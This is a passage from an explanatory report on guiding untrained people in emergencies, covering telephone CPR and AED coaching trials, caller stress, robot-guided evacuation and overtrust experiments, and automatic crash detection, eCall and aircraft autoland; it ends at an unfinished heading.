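Better landmarks can recover the lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe a small Norwegian trial of instructions that used the patient's arm and nipple line as landmarks. Nobody who heard them placed their hands on the abdomen, while 28% of the comparison group did. A Danish team rewrote the instructions for hand position, depth and rate together. People pushed deeper and started slightly sooner, and correct hand position rose to 61%. Dainty and colleagues give the earlier figure as 36%, and Chen and colleagues give it as 23%. Shortening a script therefore works when it removes questions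 and explanation, but telling the caller where to put their hands is worth the extra seconds.

### Adding a coach to a device that already talks

A call-taker may also have to coach someone through using an AED. In *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, Bang, Cho and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 90 South Korean students to use a training AED on a manikin with no coach, a coach on a voice call, or a coach on a video call. None had taken a formal course, though more than 70% had been taught something about CPR, often just in a lecture.

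| Average result | No coach | Voice coach | Video coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to switch on the AED | 33 s | 18 s | 15 s |
| Time from switching on to attaching the pads | 25 s | 52 s | 64 s |
| Total time to shock | 84 s | 94 s | 107 s |
| Score for attaching the pads (out of 2) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.97 |
| Total score (out of 10) | 4.3 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Coaching helped most with switching on the AED, which gives no prompts until it is on, and saved 15 to 18 seconds at that step. The voice coach then more than doubled the time needed to attach the pads without improving their placement. The coach could not see the manikin, and some students confused its left with their own. Attaching the pads took even longer with the video coach, but this coach could see and correct mistakes, and almost every student ended up with the pads in the right place. Once the pads were attached, all three groups took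 roughly another 25 seconds to deliver the shock.

Whether the video coach's result is worth the delay depends on what would go wrong without it. Students coached by video delivered the shock 22 seconds later than those working alone, a small loss by the European survival figures. Slightly misplaced pads may not matter much, but across the three groups, 25 students left the cover on a pad and 11 did not connect the cable. Either mistake could prevent the shock from reaching the patient. The uncoached students' faster time therefore includes attempts that would have failed on a real patient.

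None of the coaching solved the problem of bystander safety. Of the 90 students, 85 did not make sure other people were clear before the shock.

The times suggest that a human coach should get the AED open and switched on, then let the device give the instructions and interrupt only to correct an error. The trial did not test this division of labour. On a voice call the coach has to ask about errors, and the useful questions are those a novice can answer by looking, such as whether the pads are on bare skin.

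Video also helps with compressions. *A randomized controlled simulation trial comparing video-assisted with telephone-assisted and unassisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* found correct hand position at the end of the exercise in 96% of people with video coaching and 57% with a voice call. Dainty and colleagues report that in real Danish calls, the share with correct hand position rose from 56% to 72% after the dispatcher watched and commented. They also cite a Korean registry in which 14.3% of patients survived after video calls and 8.9% after audio calls. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the patients, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

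### How callers behave under real stress

The volunteers in these trials knew that nobody was dying. Recordings of real calls show how much that matters, and most of the callers are calmer than one might expect.

Researchers often rate callers on the Emotional Content and Cooperation Score, whose levels are 1 (normal conversation), 2 (anxious but cooperative), 3 (moderately upset but cooperative), 4 (uncooperative, yelling, not listening) and 5 (uncontrollable and hysterical). *Emotions in telephone calls to emergency medical services involving out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Ngo, Birnie and colleagues, 2022), a review of 13 studies, reports average scores of 1.22 and 1.44 for suspected cardiac arrest calls at two North American centres.

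One study they review, by Chien and colleagues in Taiwan, used the highest score each caller reached. Of 367 callers, 31 (8%) scored 4 or 5. Telephone CPR went ahead with 54% of these callers and 86% of the calmer ones. The distressed callers who went ahead took a median of 122 seconds to reach the first compression, compared with 170 for the calmer callers. Dispatchers may have recognised from the callers' distress how serious the situation was. The 122-second median also excludes distressed callers who never started, so it does not show that panic makes people faster.

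A Danish study, *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* (Tuffley, Folke and colleagues, 2023), used a looser definition and counted far more people as stressed. It included anyone who sounded affected or expressed worry, which covered 211 of 655 callers (32%). Of all 655 callers, 20% cried, 12% screamed and 16% did not pay attention because of stress, and some did more than one of these.

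Compressions still began in 77% of calls with a stressed caller and 74% of calls with a calm one. The calm group's result is less impressive than it looks, because a third of them were health professionals, who might have been expected to do much better. Dispatchers gave stressed callers more encouragement and more detail about how fast and deep to press, which may have made up for some of the difficulty.

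Refusal was uncommon in Denmark, at 10% of stressed callers and 6% of the rest. About a quarter of all callers could not move the patient, which is often necessary before compressions. Wording cannot give a small person the strength to drag a heavy relative off a bed, so a script needs instructions for callers who cannot move the patient as well as for those who are frightened.

Calm can be an obstacle too. Ngo and colleagues cite an Australian analysis of calls in which the call-taker identified a cardiac arrest but telephone CPR did not take place. Hysteria or panic appeared in 20% of these calls, and calm resignation or reluctance in 39%. Without a similar count for calls in which CPR took place, the figures don't establish that either emotion was the cause, but they suggest that a call-taker who listens only for panic will miss many callers who won't act.

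Dispatchers have described the extreme cases. *Dispatcher nurses' experiences of handling drones equipped with automated external defibrillators* (Dalby-Pedersen, Bergström and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten Swedish nurses. One recalled a bystander in shock who only stood and screamed. Another held back from giving a caller a second task for fear that "maybe he'll lose it a little bit". A call-handler in *All sorts of colours of emotions* could hear only screaming while counting out compressions, and doubted that the caller had the phone to her ear.

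Interviews can't show how often bystanders freeze, and the true frequency is unknown. The Taiwanese 8% and the Danish 16% are the nearest measures, but both come from what a listener can hear. The five-point scale has no category for a caller who goes silent and does nothing, and bystanders who freeze before dialling don't appear in any of the recordings.

Having a task can steady people. Call-takers in *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* said that starting CPR gave callers something to concentrate on instead of their panic. They also reassured nervous callers that they would do it together. *Telephone-Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Guided by a Telecommunicator* reports that experts advise asking for the caller's first name and using it to regain their attention. These techniques are sensible, but they are based on experience, not trials.

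### Volunteers and automated coaches

A lone caller who is doing compressions cannot also fetch an AED. Some of the Swedish nurses would never have the caller interrupt compressions to get one, while others thought a break of two or three minutes was reasonable.

Volunteer apps can spare the caller that choice by alerting people nearby. The Swedish SAMBA trial (Berglund, Hollenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared sending volunteers to collect an AED with sending them straight to the patient to start CPR. Across 947 cardiac arrests, a bystander attached an AED before the emergency services arrived in 13.2% of cases in the first group and 9.5% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the app alerted volunteers in both groups, the trial does not show whether alerting them helps.

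These volunteers had trained in CPR, so their results are weak evidence about complete beginners. Dalby-Pedersen and colleagues likewise report that AED use went well when trained volunteers or health workers were there. The apps replace a one-time operator with someone better prepared, which is often more promising than improving the script.

Automated coaching predates language models. In an American trial that Chen and colleagues summarise, people who followed an audio aid on a mobile phone gave 100 compressions a minute, compared with 44 for those without it, but started 30 seconds later. A Japanese smartphone app had a similar effect. Everyone who used it performed compressions, compared with 76% of those who didn't, and 61% asked for an AED, compared with 22%. There was an eight-second delay with the app.

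Recorded CPR instructions can work as well as a live dispatcher. In a Russian trial with 109 people, those who heard a recording scored 5.6 for their CPR and those with a dispatcher scored 5.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The recording group also started five seconds sooner. An AI voice assistant could answer questions and adapt to the caller, which the recording could not. But the dispatchers could also talk with the caller, and the people they coached scored no better, so the benefit of conversation still needs to be proven.

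Conversation should matter more when a caller is distressed, but the evidence on AI for these calls is modest. Ngo and colleagues describe a model by Chin and colleagues that analysed recordings of 337 real cardiac arrest calls to identify the 25 callers whom human reviewers had scored 4 or 5. It found 39% of them, and 73% of its flags were correct. The model did not coach anyone, and the trials of the phone aids and recorded instructions all used manikins. These results cannot show how an automated coach would handle a caller who screams, argues or puts the phone down.

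### Wording rules for the script

Dispatchers should announce CPR instead of asking whether the caller is willing. *‘We're going to do CPR’* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) studied 424 real calls and found that 43% of callers agreed when asked "do you want to do CPR?", 84% when told "we need to do CPR" and 97% when told "we are going to do CPR". Dispatchers chose their own words and may have put the question more gently to callers who already sounded reluctant, so the wording probably explains only part of the gap. Asking again is also worthwhile, since 25 of the 66 callers who first declined eventually agreed.

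Instructions that can wait should come after the first compression. In a manikin trial that Dainty and colleagues describe, telling the rescuer to undress the patient delayed the first compression from 79 to 109 seconds and made the compressions no better. An AED needs bare skin, so that instruction should come when one arrives. Rescue breaths can wait too. After an Australian service dropped the two opening breaths and told callers to concentrate on compressions, bystander CPR rose from 45% to 55%. Among patients with a treatable heart rhythm who received bystander CPR, survival rose from 21% to 29%. This was a before-and-after comparison, but evidence linking a simpler script to survival is rare.

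For compression depth, the trials favour asking for effort ("push hard and fast") over giving a measurement. If a script must include a number, it should put "at least" before it. For hand position, the trials favour naming a landmark on the body, even though this makes the script longer.

A call-taker can set the rhythm of compressions better with a sound than with a number. With a metronome on the line, 32 of 33 people in a Korean trial kept to the recommended rate, compared with 5 of 34 without it. But the metronome group made more shallow compressions, so the call-taker has to keep telling them to push hard.

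Some extra instructions that seem helpful don't improve CPR, and some delay it. Telling callers to put the phone down made no difference to their CPR in a trial with 215 people. Switching to speakerphone and coaching continuously cut pauses from 64 seconds to 12, but the extra instructions delayed the first compression by a minute.

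## An evacuation experiment: stress and obedience to a robot

A caller who obeys a CPR script usually does the right thing, because the script is sound. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and four colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would also obey a guide that had just proved unreliable.

The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, did not know that the experiment involved an emergency. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told them to follow a robot to a conference room and read an article there, and said they were also testing how well the robot guided people. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had a red base on wheels, two arms for pointing and a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot".

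In the experiment described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot drove straight to the conference room for some volunteers, but for others it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot stood in the smoke with its lights on, pointing towards a back exit the volunteer had never seen. The door they had come in by had an exit sign, but the back exit did not.

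*Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, reports that the main experiment had 26 participants, 13 for each kind of earlier guidance. All 26 followed the robot. The team then tried three variations to find out what would make people stop following it. In one, an experimenter said that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot was immobilised, and in the third, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in.

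| Robot's behaviour | People | Followed it | Stayed beside it | Went to the front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided well beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided badly beforehand | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken or immobilised | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to the dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The third row comes from subtraction. In BTPM NPR's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette gave the totals for all 42 people, and Gizmodo Australia reported what the six people in the last row did. Two squeezed past a couch into the dark room, and two stood by the robot until the researchers came to get them. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

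The table leaves out people who never reached the choice, so "everyone followed" means everyone who came out and saw the robot. According to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016), 30 people started the main experiment, but two never left the conference room and the researchers removed two more from the study.

### Trust, or the only guidance people noticed?

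The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure, which people are more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Some participants said they followed it because of its sign, and according to Wagner's slides, participants said they trusted it. The researchers thought people believed in the robot's stated purpose even after watching it fail at a similar task.

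That reading is plausible, but following the robot was also a sensible choice. The back exit was real, and the smoke was in the hallway participants had used to enter. Gizmodo Australia points out that participants may have assumed the robot was programmed to choose the best way out, perhaps because the fire was near the front door. A robot getting lost on the way to a conference room is some evidence that it navigates poorly, but a person facing smoke has little other guidance.

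Only the six people sent to the dark room received a clearly wrong instruction, and two of them obeyed it. With so few people, the true rate of obedience could be from about 4% to 78%. The main result is more certain, because all 13 people whom the robot had guided badly still followed it, which means the true rate is probably at least 79%.

Besides the robot, participants had an exit sign and knew the way they had come. But according to Wagner's slides, few noticed the sign and most concentrated on the robot, so for many the robot was probably the only guidance they were aware of. A useful comparison would have been a plain illuminated arrow pointing to the same back exit. If people had followed the arrow just as readily, the result would provide little evidence about trust in robots.

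The researchers offered other explanations. Participants may have realised that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought that following the robot was part of the experiment. The last explanation is a serious problem because the researchers had told participants that they were testing the robot's guidance. Participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism.

People leaving a building in an emergency tend to use the door they came in by, and sometimes ignore a nearer exit. All 26 people in the experiment went a different way, which supports the view that the robot had real influence.

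### The virtual experiments found less obedience

The same group had obtained quite different results in two online experiments, reported in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017). Participants had to find their way out of a maze resembling an office, and before each of two rounds they chose whether to use a guide robot. In the first round the robot led them straight to the exit, took a roundabout route, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

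In the first experiment, 106 people would lose a $1 bonus if they were slow. In the second, 129 people had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency. The researchers compared the second-round choices of people who had used the robot in the first round.

| | Chose it again after good guidance | Chose it again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus at stake | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Survival at stake | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |

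With survival at stake, about half of the people abandoned a robot that had failed them once, while none of the 13 in the smoky hallway did. The difference is too large to attribute to chance.

The comments also show that people's use of a robot is a poor measure of their trust in it. With a bonus at stake, 20 of the 42 people who went back to the bad robot did not report trusting it, and 12 of those 20 gave curiosity as their reason. Others thought that a poor guide was better than none. People in the hallway may have had similar motives, but the researchers could observe only whether they followed the robot.

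*The Development of Overtrust*, a later analysis of human–robot interaction, suggests that people trust a faulty robot more when they feel they are in danger, partly because they can shift responsibility to it. The group's own data give this idea little support. In the online experiments, 85% of people chose the robot in the first round when money was at stake, but only 70% did when survival was. Many said they did not want to trust a machine with their life. Although the danger was imaginary and the robot looked different in the two experiments, this difference is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

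People also comply with physical robots when there is no emergency. Wagner's slides describe an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse, 80% let it in. Of the 15 people who said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 opened the door anyway. Robinette and colleagues cite two more studies, by Bainbridge and colleagues and by Salem and colleagues, in which people carried out odd requests from a robot. In the study by Salem and colleagues, people did so even after the robot had made errors.

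A robot's physical presence therefore explains the difference at least as well as danger does, and so does the way the choice was presented. Online participants chose from a menu before they started moving, after reading that about half of people survived without a robot. In the hallway, a brightly lit robot was already pointing the way, and anyone who refused to follow it would have had to think of an alternative.

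### When a crowd runs the other way

Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports how many people in another virtual experiment followed a robot to an exit on the right, depending on whether the robot had made a mistake earlier and whether a crowd gave conflicting guidance by running to the left. In one version, a single robot led the person all the way. In the other, robots stationed along the route each pointed the person to the next robot.

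| What the person had seen | Followed one robot all the way | Followed a chain of robots |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running left | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd running left | under 12% | 3% |

The crowd reduced compliance more than the earlier mistake did. If the same is true in a real building, the 2016 result depended heavily on each person being alone with the robot. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found in a similar simulation that explanations made people more likely to follow the robot when its directions differed from the crowd's movement.

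A larger physical experiment has since found almost as much compliance as the original. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Overall, 95.28% followed it. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people, so the calculation probably left out a few participants.

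This strengthens the finding that people follow a robot that is physically present. It is weaker evidence of overtrust, because following a robot to an unfamiliar exit is not necessarily a mistake. The experiment also casts doubt on the virtual comparison of robot designs, in which online participants mostly ignored the chain of robots. Here, people evacuated faster with an approach that used several robots. Wagner concedes that the group's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical experiments have had "mixed results".

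### What stress does to a decision

Stress affects several abilities a person needs to question an instruction. Grant Shields and colleagues' 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies found that acute stress impairs working memory, which holds information in mind during use, and makes it harder to switch between ways of thinking. Someone in a smoky hallway who doubts a robot has to remember the way in, compare it with the way the robot is pointing, and perhaps change plans.

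Stress also changes how people look for options. In a 1987 experiment by the psychologist Giora Keinan, people who expected painful electric shocks often chose an answer before looking at all the alternatives, and they scanned them less systematically. The participants who watched the robot and missed the exit sign behaved similarly, although a calm person might also look at a flashing robot first.

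A 2012 review by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand concluded that stress often leads to worse decisions. One possible reason it gave is that people don't adjust enough from their first, automatic response. In an evacuation, that response might be to follow whoever is pointing, but it might equally be to leave by the familiar door. Laboratory findings on stress therefore don't predict that a frightened person will obey a machine.

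Stress can also stop people from acting at all. John Leach, a psychologist who studies survival, argued in 2004 that people freeze in disasters because they have no prepared response. Untrained people have to work out what to do, which takes longer than recalling a trained response, and danger slows the process further while the situation keeps changing. If he is right, an instruction that supplies the first action could partly substitute for training.

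It is unclear how much stress the 2016 experiment caused. Wagner's 2021 paper says that a fight-or-flight response occurs only if people believe they may be in danger, and the participants had rated the emergency as unrealistic. They did report more confusion. No group faced the same choice without smoke and an alarm, so the experiment cannot show that stress caused the obedience.

Experiments on time pressure and AI advice are easier to control but less like a real emergency. In a 2024 experiment with logic puzzles, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure changed how people used different kinds of AI help, and that the effect depended on how prone each person was to over-rely on AI. A puzzle deadline hurries people without frightening them, so the results don't show what a frightened person would do.

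Researchers cannot ethically put people in real danger to study how stress affects obedience to a robot. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality system built partly because realistic crisis experiments are hard to stage. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) lists questions the earlier work left open, including whether the type of emergency or a robot's humanlike appearance makes a difference.

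### Three failures with different remedies

In an emergency like those in these experiments, a person can fail to act, obey a wrong instruction or reject a right one. A remedy for one of these errors can make another worse.

The evidence is strongest for failure to act, because it appears in records of real emergencies as well as in experiments. Bystanders don't use an AED in most cardiac arrests, though often because none is within reach. Wagner's 2021 paper reports that many people do nothing when they hear a fire alarm because they assume it is false, and that some people were still at their desks six hours after the 1993 evacuation of the World Trade Center began.

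The remedy is for the system to approach the person and give them one thing to do. Robinette told BTPM NPR that something that comes up to you and tells you to leave is harder to ignore than an alarm on the wall. This is reasonable, but the evacuation experiments have mostly measured whether people follow a robot. Testing whether a robot reduces inaction would require comparing how soon people leave with and without one.

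The evidence on obeying wrong instructions is more mixed. Automation bias is well documented in other tasks, but the direct evidence for untrained people in a staged fire is that two out of six obeyed. People do get wrong instructions in real emergencies. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, announcements told people evacuating to return to their desks.

The 2016 paper concludes that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Indicating a malfunction works for a jammed motor, but not for a case Wagner raises, in which a robot with an outdated map confidently leads people to an exit that no longer exists. Someone has to find that error before the emergency, and Wagner recommends testing the robots every year, like other emergency equipment. Because of overtrust and other risks, *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026)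 goes further and favours robots that keep out of people's way instead of leading them.

A robot that detects a fault should report it while people are deciding whether to follow. In the 2016 experiment, errors during the emergency made participants hesitate, while errors a few minutes earlier had no visible effect. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner ran a virtual office evacuation with 319 people. They found that an apology or a promise to do better could restore trust if the robot gave it while asking people to follow again, but not if it did so straight after the mistake.

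The findings conflict most on the third failure, rejecting a correct instruction. In the online experiments, half of the participants stopped following a robot after one failure, and many followed a crowd instead of a robot that had made no mistake. In the physical experiments, almost everyone followed the robot. Until someone tests a physical robot against a crowd, designers can't assume that people in a busy building will follow a robot as readily as lone volunteers did in a hallway.

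Explanations, apologies and an air of authority all make people less likely to reject a robot's directions, and Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures. But a robot with the wrong map can say "the other exit is blocked" just as convincingly as one with the right map. A design that raises the share of people who follow correct directions may raise the share who follow wrong ones by as much, so researchers need to measure both.

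## Crash detection and emergency autoland: acting when nobody answers

A robot that approaches people in a smoky hallway may get them moving, but it can't help someone who has passed out. Some systems handle this problem by acting unless a person stops them. Phones and watches that detect a car crash call the emergency services if the owner doesn't respond, and some small aircraft can land themselves if the pilot doesn't. A system's default on silence is what it does when the user doesn't answer. For crash detection and autoland, that default is to act, as it is for a fully automatic AED.

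### From the sensor to the call

Apple released Crash Detection in September 2022 and switches it on by default. The device combines readings from its motion sensors, GPS, barometer and microphone to recognise a severe car crash. Apple gives this sequence for what follows:

1. The device sounds an alarm and displays an alert for 10 seconds. An iPhone also reads the alert aloud, and a watch taps the wearer's wrist. The user can call for help or dismiss the alert.
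2. If the user does neither, a 30-second countdown begins. The device makes loud whooping sounds, and the phone vibrates hard and flashes its lights.
3. When the countdown ends, the device calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message that reports a severe crash, an unresponsive owner and the location. The message repeats every five seconds, more quietly after the first time so that anyone nearby can talk to the dispatcher.
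4. The device also sends the location to any emergency contacts the user has listed.

If the owner never touches the device, it places an emergency call about 40 seconds after the first alarm. In an earlier version of Apple's instructions, the second countdown lasted only 10 seconds, so the total delay was about 20 seconds.

Google leaves more to the owner, who has to turn the feature on in the phone's safety app (Google, *Car Crash Detection on Pixel*). *Pixel's Car crash detection finally expands to five more countries* (Android Central, 2023) reports that after a crash the user has 60 seconds to choose between "I'm OK" and a call to 911, the American emergency number. Requiring people to turn the feature on prevents false alarms from those who never open the app, but also leaves them without its help in a real crash.

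Apple's watches have a separate feature for falls, which checks whether the wearer is moving before it calls for help. According to Apple, the watch calls automatically after a hard fall only if the wearer has been immobile for about a minute. If the wearer is moving, it waits for a response. Someone who falls while running for a bus and gets up again can therefore ignore the alert without summoning an ambulance. Apple describes no such check for Crash Detection, which calls whenever the user doesn't respond.

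### Why the countdown asks for a veto

Crash Detection lets the owner veto an emergency call rather than requiring approval for it, because an unconscious driver, who needs the call most, could not give approval. Baum and Laux draw this distinction between veto and approval.

The veto also requires very little knowledge. A skier knows there has been no car crash and can dismiss the alarm without understanding the sensors. A driver with a head injury may be less able to judge whether help is needed, but the call still goes out if the driver does nothing.

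All this depends on the owner noticing the alert, which is the first step in Cranor's framework. An unconscious driver doesn't respond, but neither does a skier whose phone is under three layers of clothing. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of injury after a real collision on an empty road than on a ski slope, where it usually means the owner didn't hear the alert.

### Skiers and roller coasters

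False calls began within weeks of the release. *WCPO* (2022) reports that iPhones on a roller coaster at the Kings Island amusement park made 12 calls to the emergency centre in Warren County, Ohio, from 18 September to 9 October 2022.

The ski season brought many more. The dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November 2022, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. The Colorado Sun (2022) reported that 71 such calls came from the county's four ski areas on one December weekend, and none involved an emergency. Grand County, also in Colorado, was getting 20 to 30 a day. A dispatch supervisor in Summit County, Utah, expected 20 to 25 a day in the busy season, according to KPCW's *Apple technology helps local dispatchers handle skiing accidents* (2022).

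Some of the calls were useful. The Utah supervisor said that in serious cases they helped dispatchers send ski patrol to injured people. In Vail, two iPhones reported the same real car crash. But The New York Times' *My Watch Thinks I'm Dead* (2023) found that dispatchers in Colorado had trouble recalling a skier whom a watch had saved.

A silent call takes far more work than one in which the owner answers. In Summit County, Colorado, the dispatcher first called back. If nobody picked up, a sheriff's sergeant tried calling and texting, then asked ski patrol to check the location. By noon on one Sunday, 11 of the dispatch centre's 30 calls had been crash notifications, and the sergeant had passed four cases to ski patrol.

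The sheriff of Cook County, Minnesota, counted 155 false calls from 1 December, according to FOX 29's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* adds that they took up nearly 30 hours of staff time, or about 12 minutes each, in a county with one dispatcher on duty at a time. At that rate, the 524 notifications in Summit County, Colorado, in January would have taken roughly 100 hours, although the two counties handled them differently.

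In late December 2022, Grand County's sheriff reversed the default and decided that dispatchers should ignore crash calls from the slopes if nobody spoke. The phone makes these calls because its owner has not responded, so an unconscious skier would get no help from them.

The sheriff had grounds for the decision. None of the silent calls had been a real emergency, and someone who falls on a busy slope usually has other skiers nearby who can phone. But the rule leaves out the person who hits a tree while skiing alone, who would benefit most from an automatic call.

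### What Apple changed

Apple sent four representatives to Colorado's Summit County dispatch centre for a day in January 2023. The company told The New York Times that the features had already helped save several lives, and that software updates in late 2022 were meant to reduce false calls. Apple's *About iOS 16 Updates* lists "Crash Detection optimisations" in four releases, with no description of the changes.

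The first updates made no obvious difference. The county's sheriff told The Colorado Sun that Apple had promised fewer calls after an update, but that the numbers had not changed. The monthly totals kept rising after that, but the slopes were also getting busier, so the rise is weak evidence against the updates. The totals also don't cover the later releases or a season with the longer countdown.

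Thirty seconds should help people who need time to dig a phone out of a pocket. It won't help those who don't hear or feel the alert, a problem dispatchers thought was common. CTIF's *Sudden stops or non urgent falls can trigger smartphone* reports one sergeant's explanation that skiers keep their devices in backpacks and inner pockets to protect them from the cold.

A check for movement, like the one Apple uses for falls, might separate more of these skiers from people in trouble. On the road, though, it could miss an injured driver who is moving but still needs an ambulance. A phone with GPS could perhaps apply the check only on ski slopes.

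### How many automatic calls are real?

Counts from ski resorts can't give a false-alarm rate for phones in general, because they come from the places where the sensors do worst. Some call centres have no count. The Durango Herald describes one in Colorado that suspected wearable devices were causing a 25% rise in misdials and silent calls, but did not record which calls came from those devices.

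The data for cars are better. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to carry eCall, which phones the emergency services automatically after a crash or when an occupant presses a button. *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland* (Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,886 eCall events from April 2021 to September 2025. Of the 2,905 events it could identify as automatic, 55.3% were false, compared with 94.0% of the 14,024 that someone had started with the button.

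British figures show the same pattern. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) reports that about a third of automatic calls and three quarters of calls made with the button were false alarms in 2024.

The sensors therefore did better than the people. Most of the people had pressed the button by accident or to see what it did, rather than because they had misjudged an emergency. Making a button easy for a frightened beginner to press also makes accidental presses easier. Finnish dispatchers mentioned new owners, children and tourists, and the British report adds demonstrations at dealerships. Most of the false button calls in Finland ended quickly, with a median of 18 seconds, as one would expect if people noticed their mistake.

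The Finnish false-alarm rate for automatic calls may be too low. Mesimäki and colleagues counted a call as valid if the emergency centre treated it as a real task, whatever the crew found on arrival. Rescue workers interviewed for the study said almost all the eCall alarms they had encountered were false. Some of the 44.7% of automatic calls counted as valid may therefore have been false alarms too.

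Even a very accurate sensor produces many false alarms when emergencies are rare. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* tested a research prototype with 23 people at high risk of falling, who carried it for a total of 2,070 days. The phone classified nearly 15 million events and detected 27 of the 37 falls. It ignored more than 99.9% of the harmless events and raised one false alarm every 46 days. Yet only 37.5% of its alarms were real falls, because harmless movements far outnumbered falls.

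### Who pays for a false alarm

A false call means a short conversation at most for the phone's owner, who often doesn't know that it happened. But it takes up staff time at the emergency centre, and other callers may have to wait. Dispatchers in Colorado sometimes had to put real emergencies on hold to deal with crash notifications. On the Sunday that The New York Times described, a 78-year-old driver who was having trouble breathing phoned while the automatic calls kept coming.

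Finnish rescue workers pointed out that an unnecessary trip at emergency speed endangers the crew and everyone else on the road. Trina Dummer, who ran the Colorado centre, also said the calls were desensitising her team. Too many approval prompts desensitise users in the same way, but here a whole county depends on the professionals who are losing their alertness.

Dummer suggested that Apple set up its own call centre. Some carmakers already send eCalls first to a service centre, which passes on only those that seem real. Of the calls that reached Finnish emergency centres this way, 1.9% were false, compared with 87.6% of those that came directly. Direct calls include most of the accidental button presses, so part of the gap may reflect differences between cars. Still, these services supplied 45% of the eCall events to which Finland sent help, but only 8.1% of the total.

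The extra step can delay help, and researchers can't tell from a count of the calls that got through whether a service centre dismissed a real emergency. But the step shifts most of the burden of false alarms to the company that makes the detector, which gives the company a reason to improve the detector.

The benefit of automatic calls also varies by place. Mesimäki and colleagues estimated that automatic eCall saved one life in Finland from 2019 to 2023. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, notes that this is a statistical estimate and that the researchers did not identify a specific accident. Only about one car in eight had the system by 2025, and someone else usually reports a serious crash within minutes.

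A call from the car or phone matters most when nobody else saw the crash. Late one evening in June 2025, a driver went off a Welsh mountain pass and rolled down the slope, and her iPhone raised the alarm, according to Highways News' *One life saved, one wasted call-out*. A year later, firefighters in Eugene, Oregon, rescued a driver from a steep embankment after the driver's watch alerted 911, according to KLCC's *Smartwatch crash detection leads to rescue on steep embankment in South Eugene* (2026). The RAC Foundation cites a 2023 crash in Cardiff that killed three people, badly injured two and went undiscovered for 46 hours.

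### One button for a passenger

A passenger beside an unconscious pilot is in a worse position than any of these drivers, because nobody can reach the aircraft to help. In 2019 Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, introduced its Autoland system for small aircraft, which often fly with a single pilot and passengers who have never touched the controls.

The passenger has to realise that the pilot can't fly, then lift a guard and press one button. The cockpit screens then replace the usual instruments with a map and plain-language messages about what will happen next. The passenger can talk to air traffic control by following instructions on the screen, but doesn't have to.

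The aircraft does the rest:

1. It chooses an airport, taking account of distance, runway length, weather, terrain and fuel.
2. It broadcasts its position and intentions by radio, so that controllers can keep other aircraft away.
3. It flies to the airport, descends and lines up with the runway.
4. It lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engine, so that people can get out without walking into a turning propeller.

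Autoland can also start without anyone pressing the button if the pilot stops responding, for example after the cabin loses pressure. Lack of oxygen dulls a pilot's judgement, often before the pilot notices anything wrong, so a system that relied on the pilot to ask for help might act too late.

A pilot who is fit to fly can cancel Autoland at any time with the autopilot button or the disconnect switch on the controls. A passenger could press either one by accident, so after a cancellation the screen shows how to restart Autoland.

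The design leaves the passenger one hard judgement, whether the pilot is incapacitated or only resting or busy. Waiting for certainty could be fatal, as it could be with cardiac arrest. Activating autoland by mistake does little harm, because an alert pilot can cancel it. Passengers therefore need to be told before take-off to press the button if in doubt.

The eCall figures show that people can set off a distress button by accident when it is easy to press. A guard over the button prevents many accidental presses, but it can also make the button look forbidden to a passenger who is already afraid of doing something wrong.

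### The first emergency use

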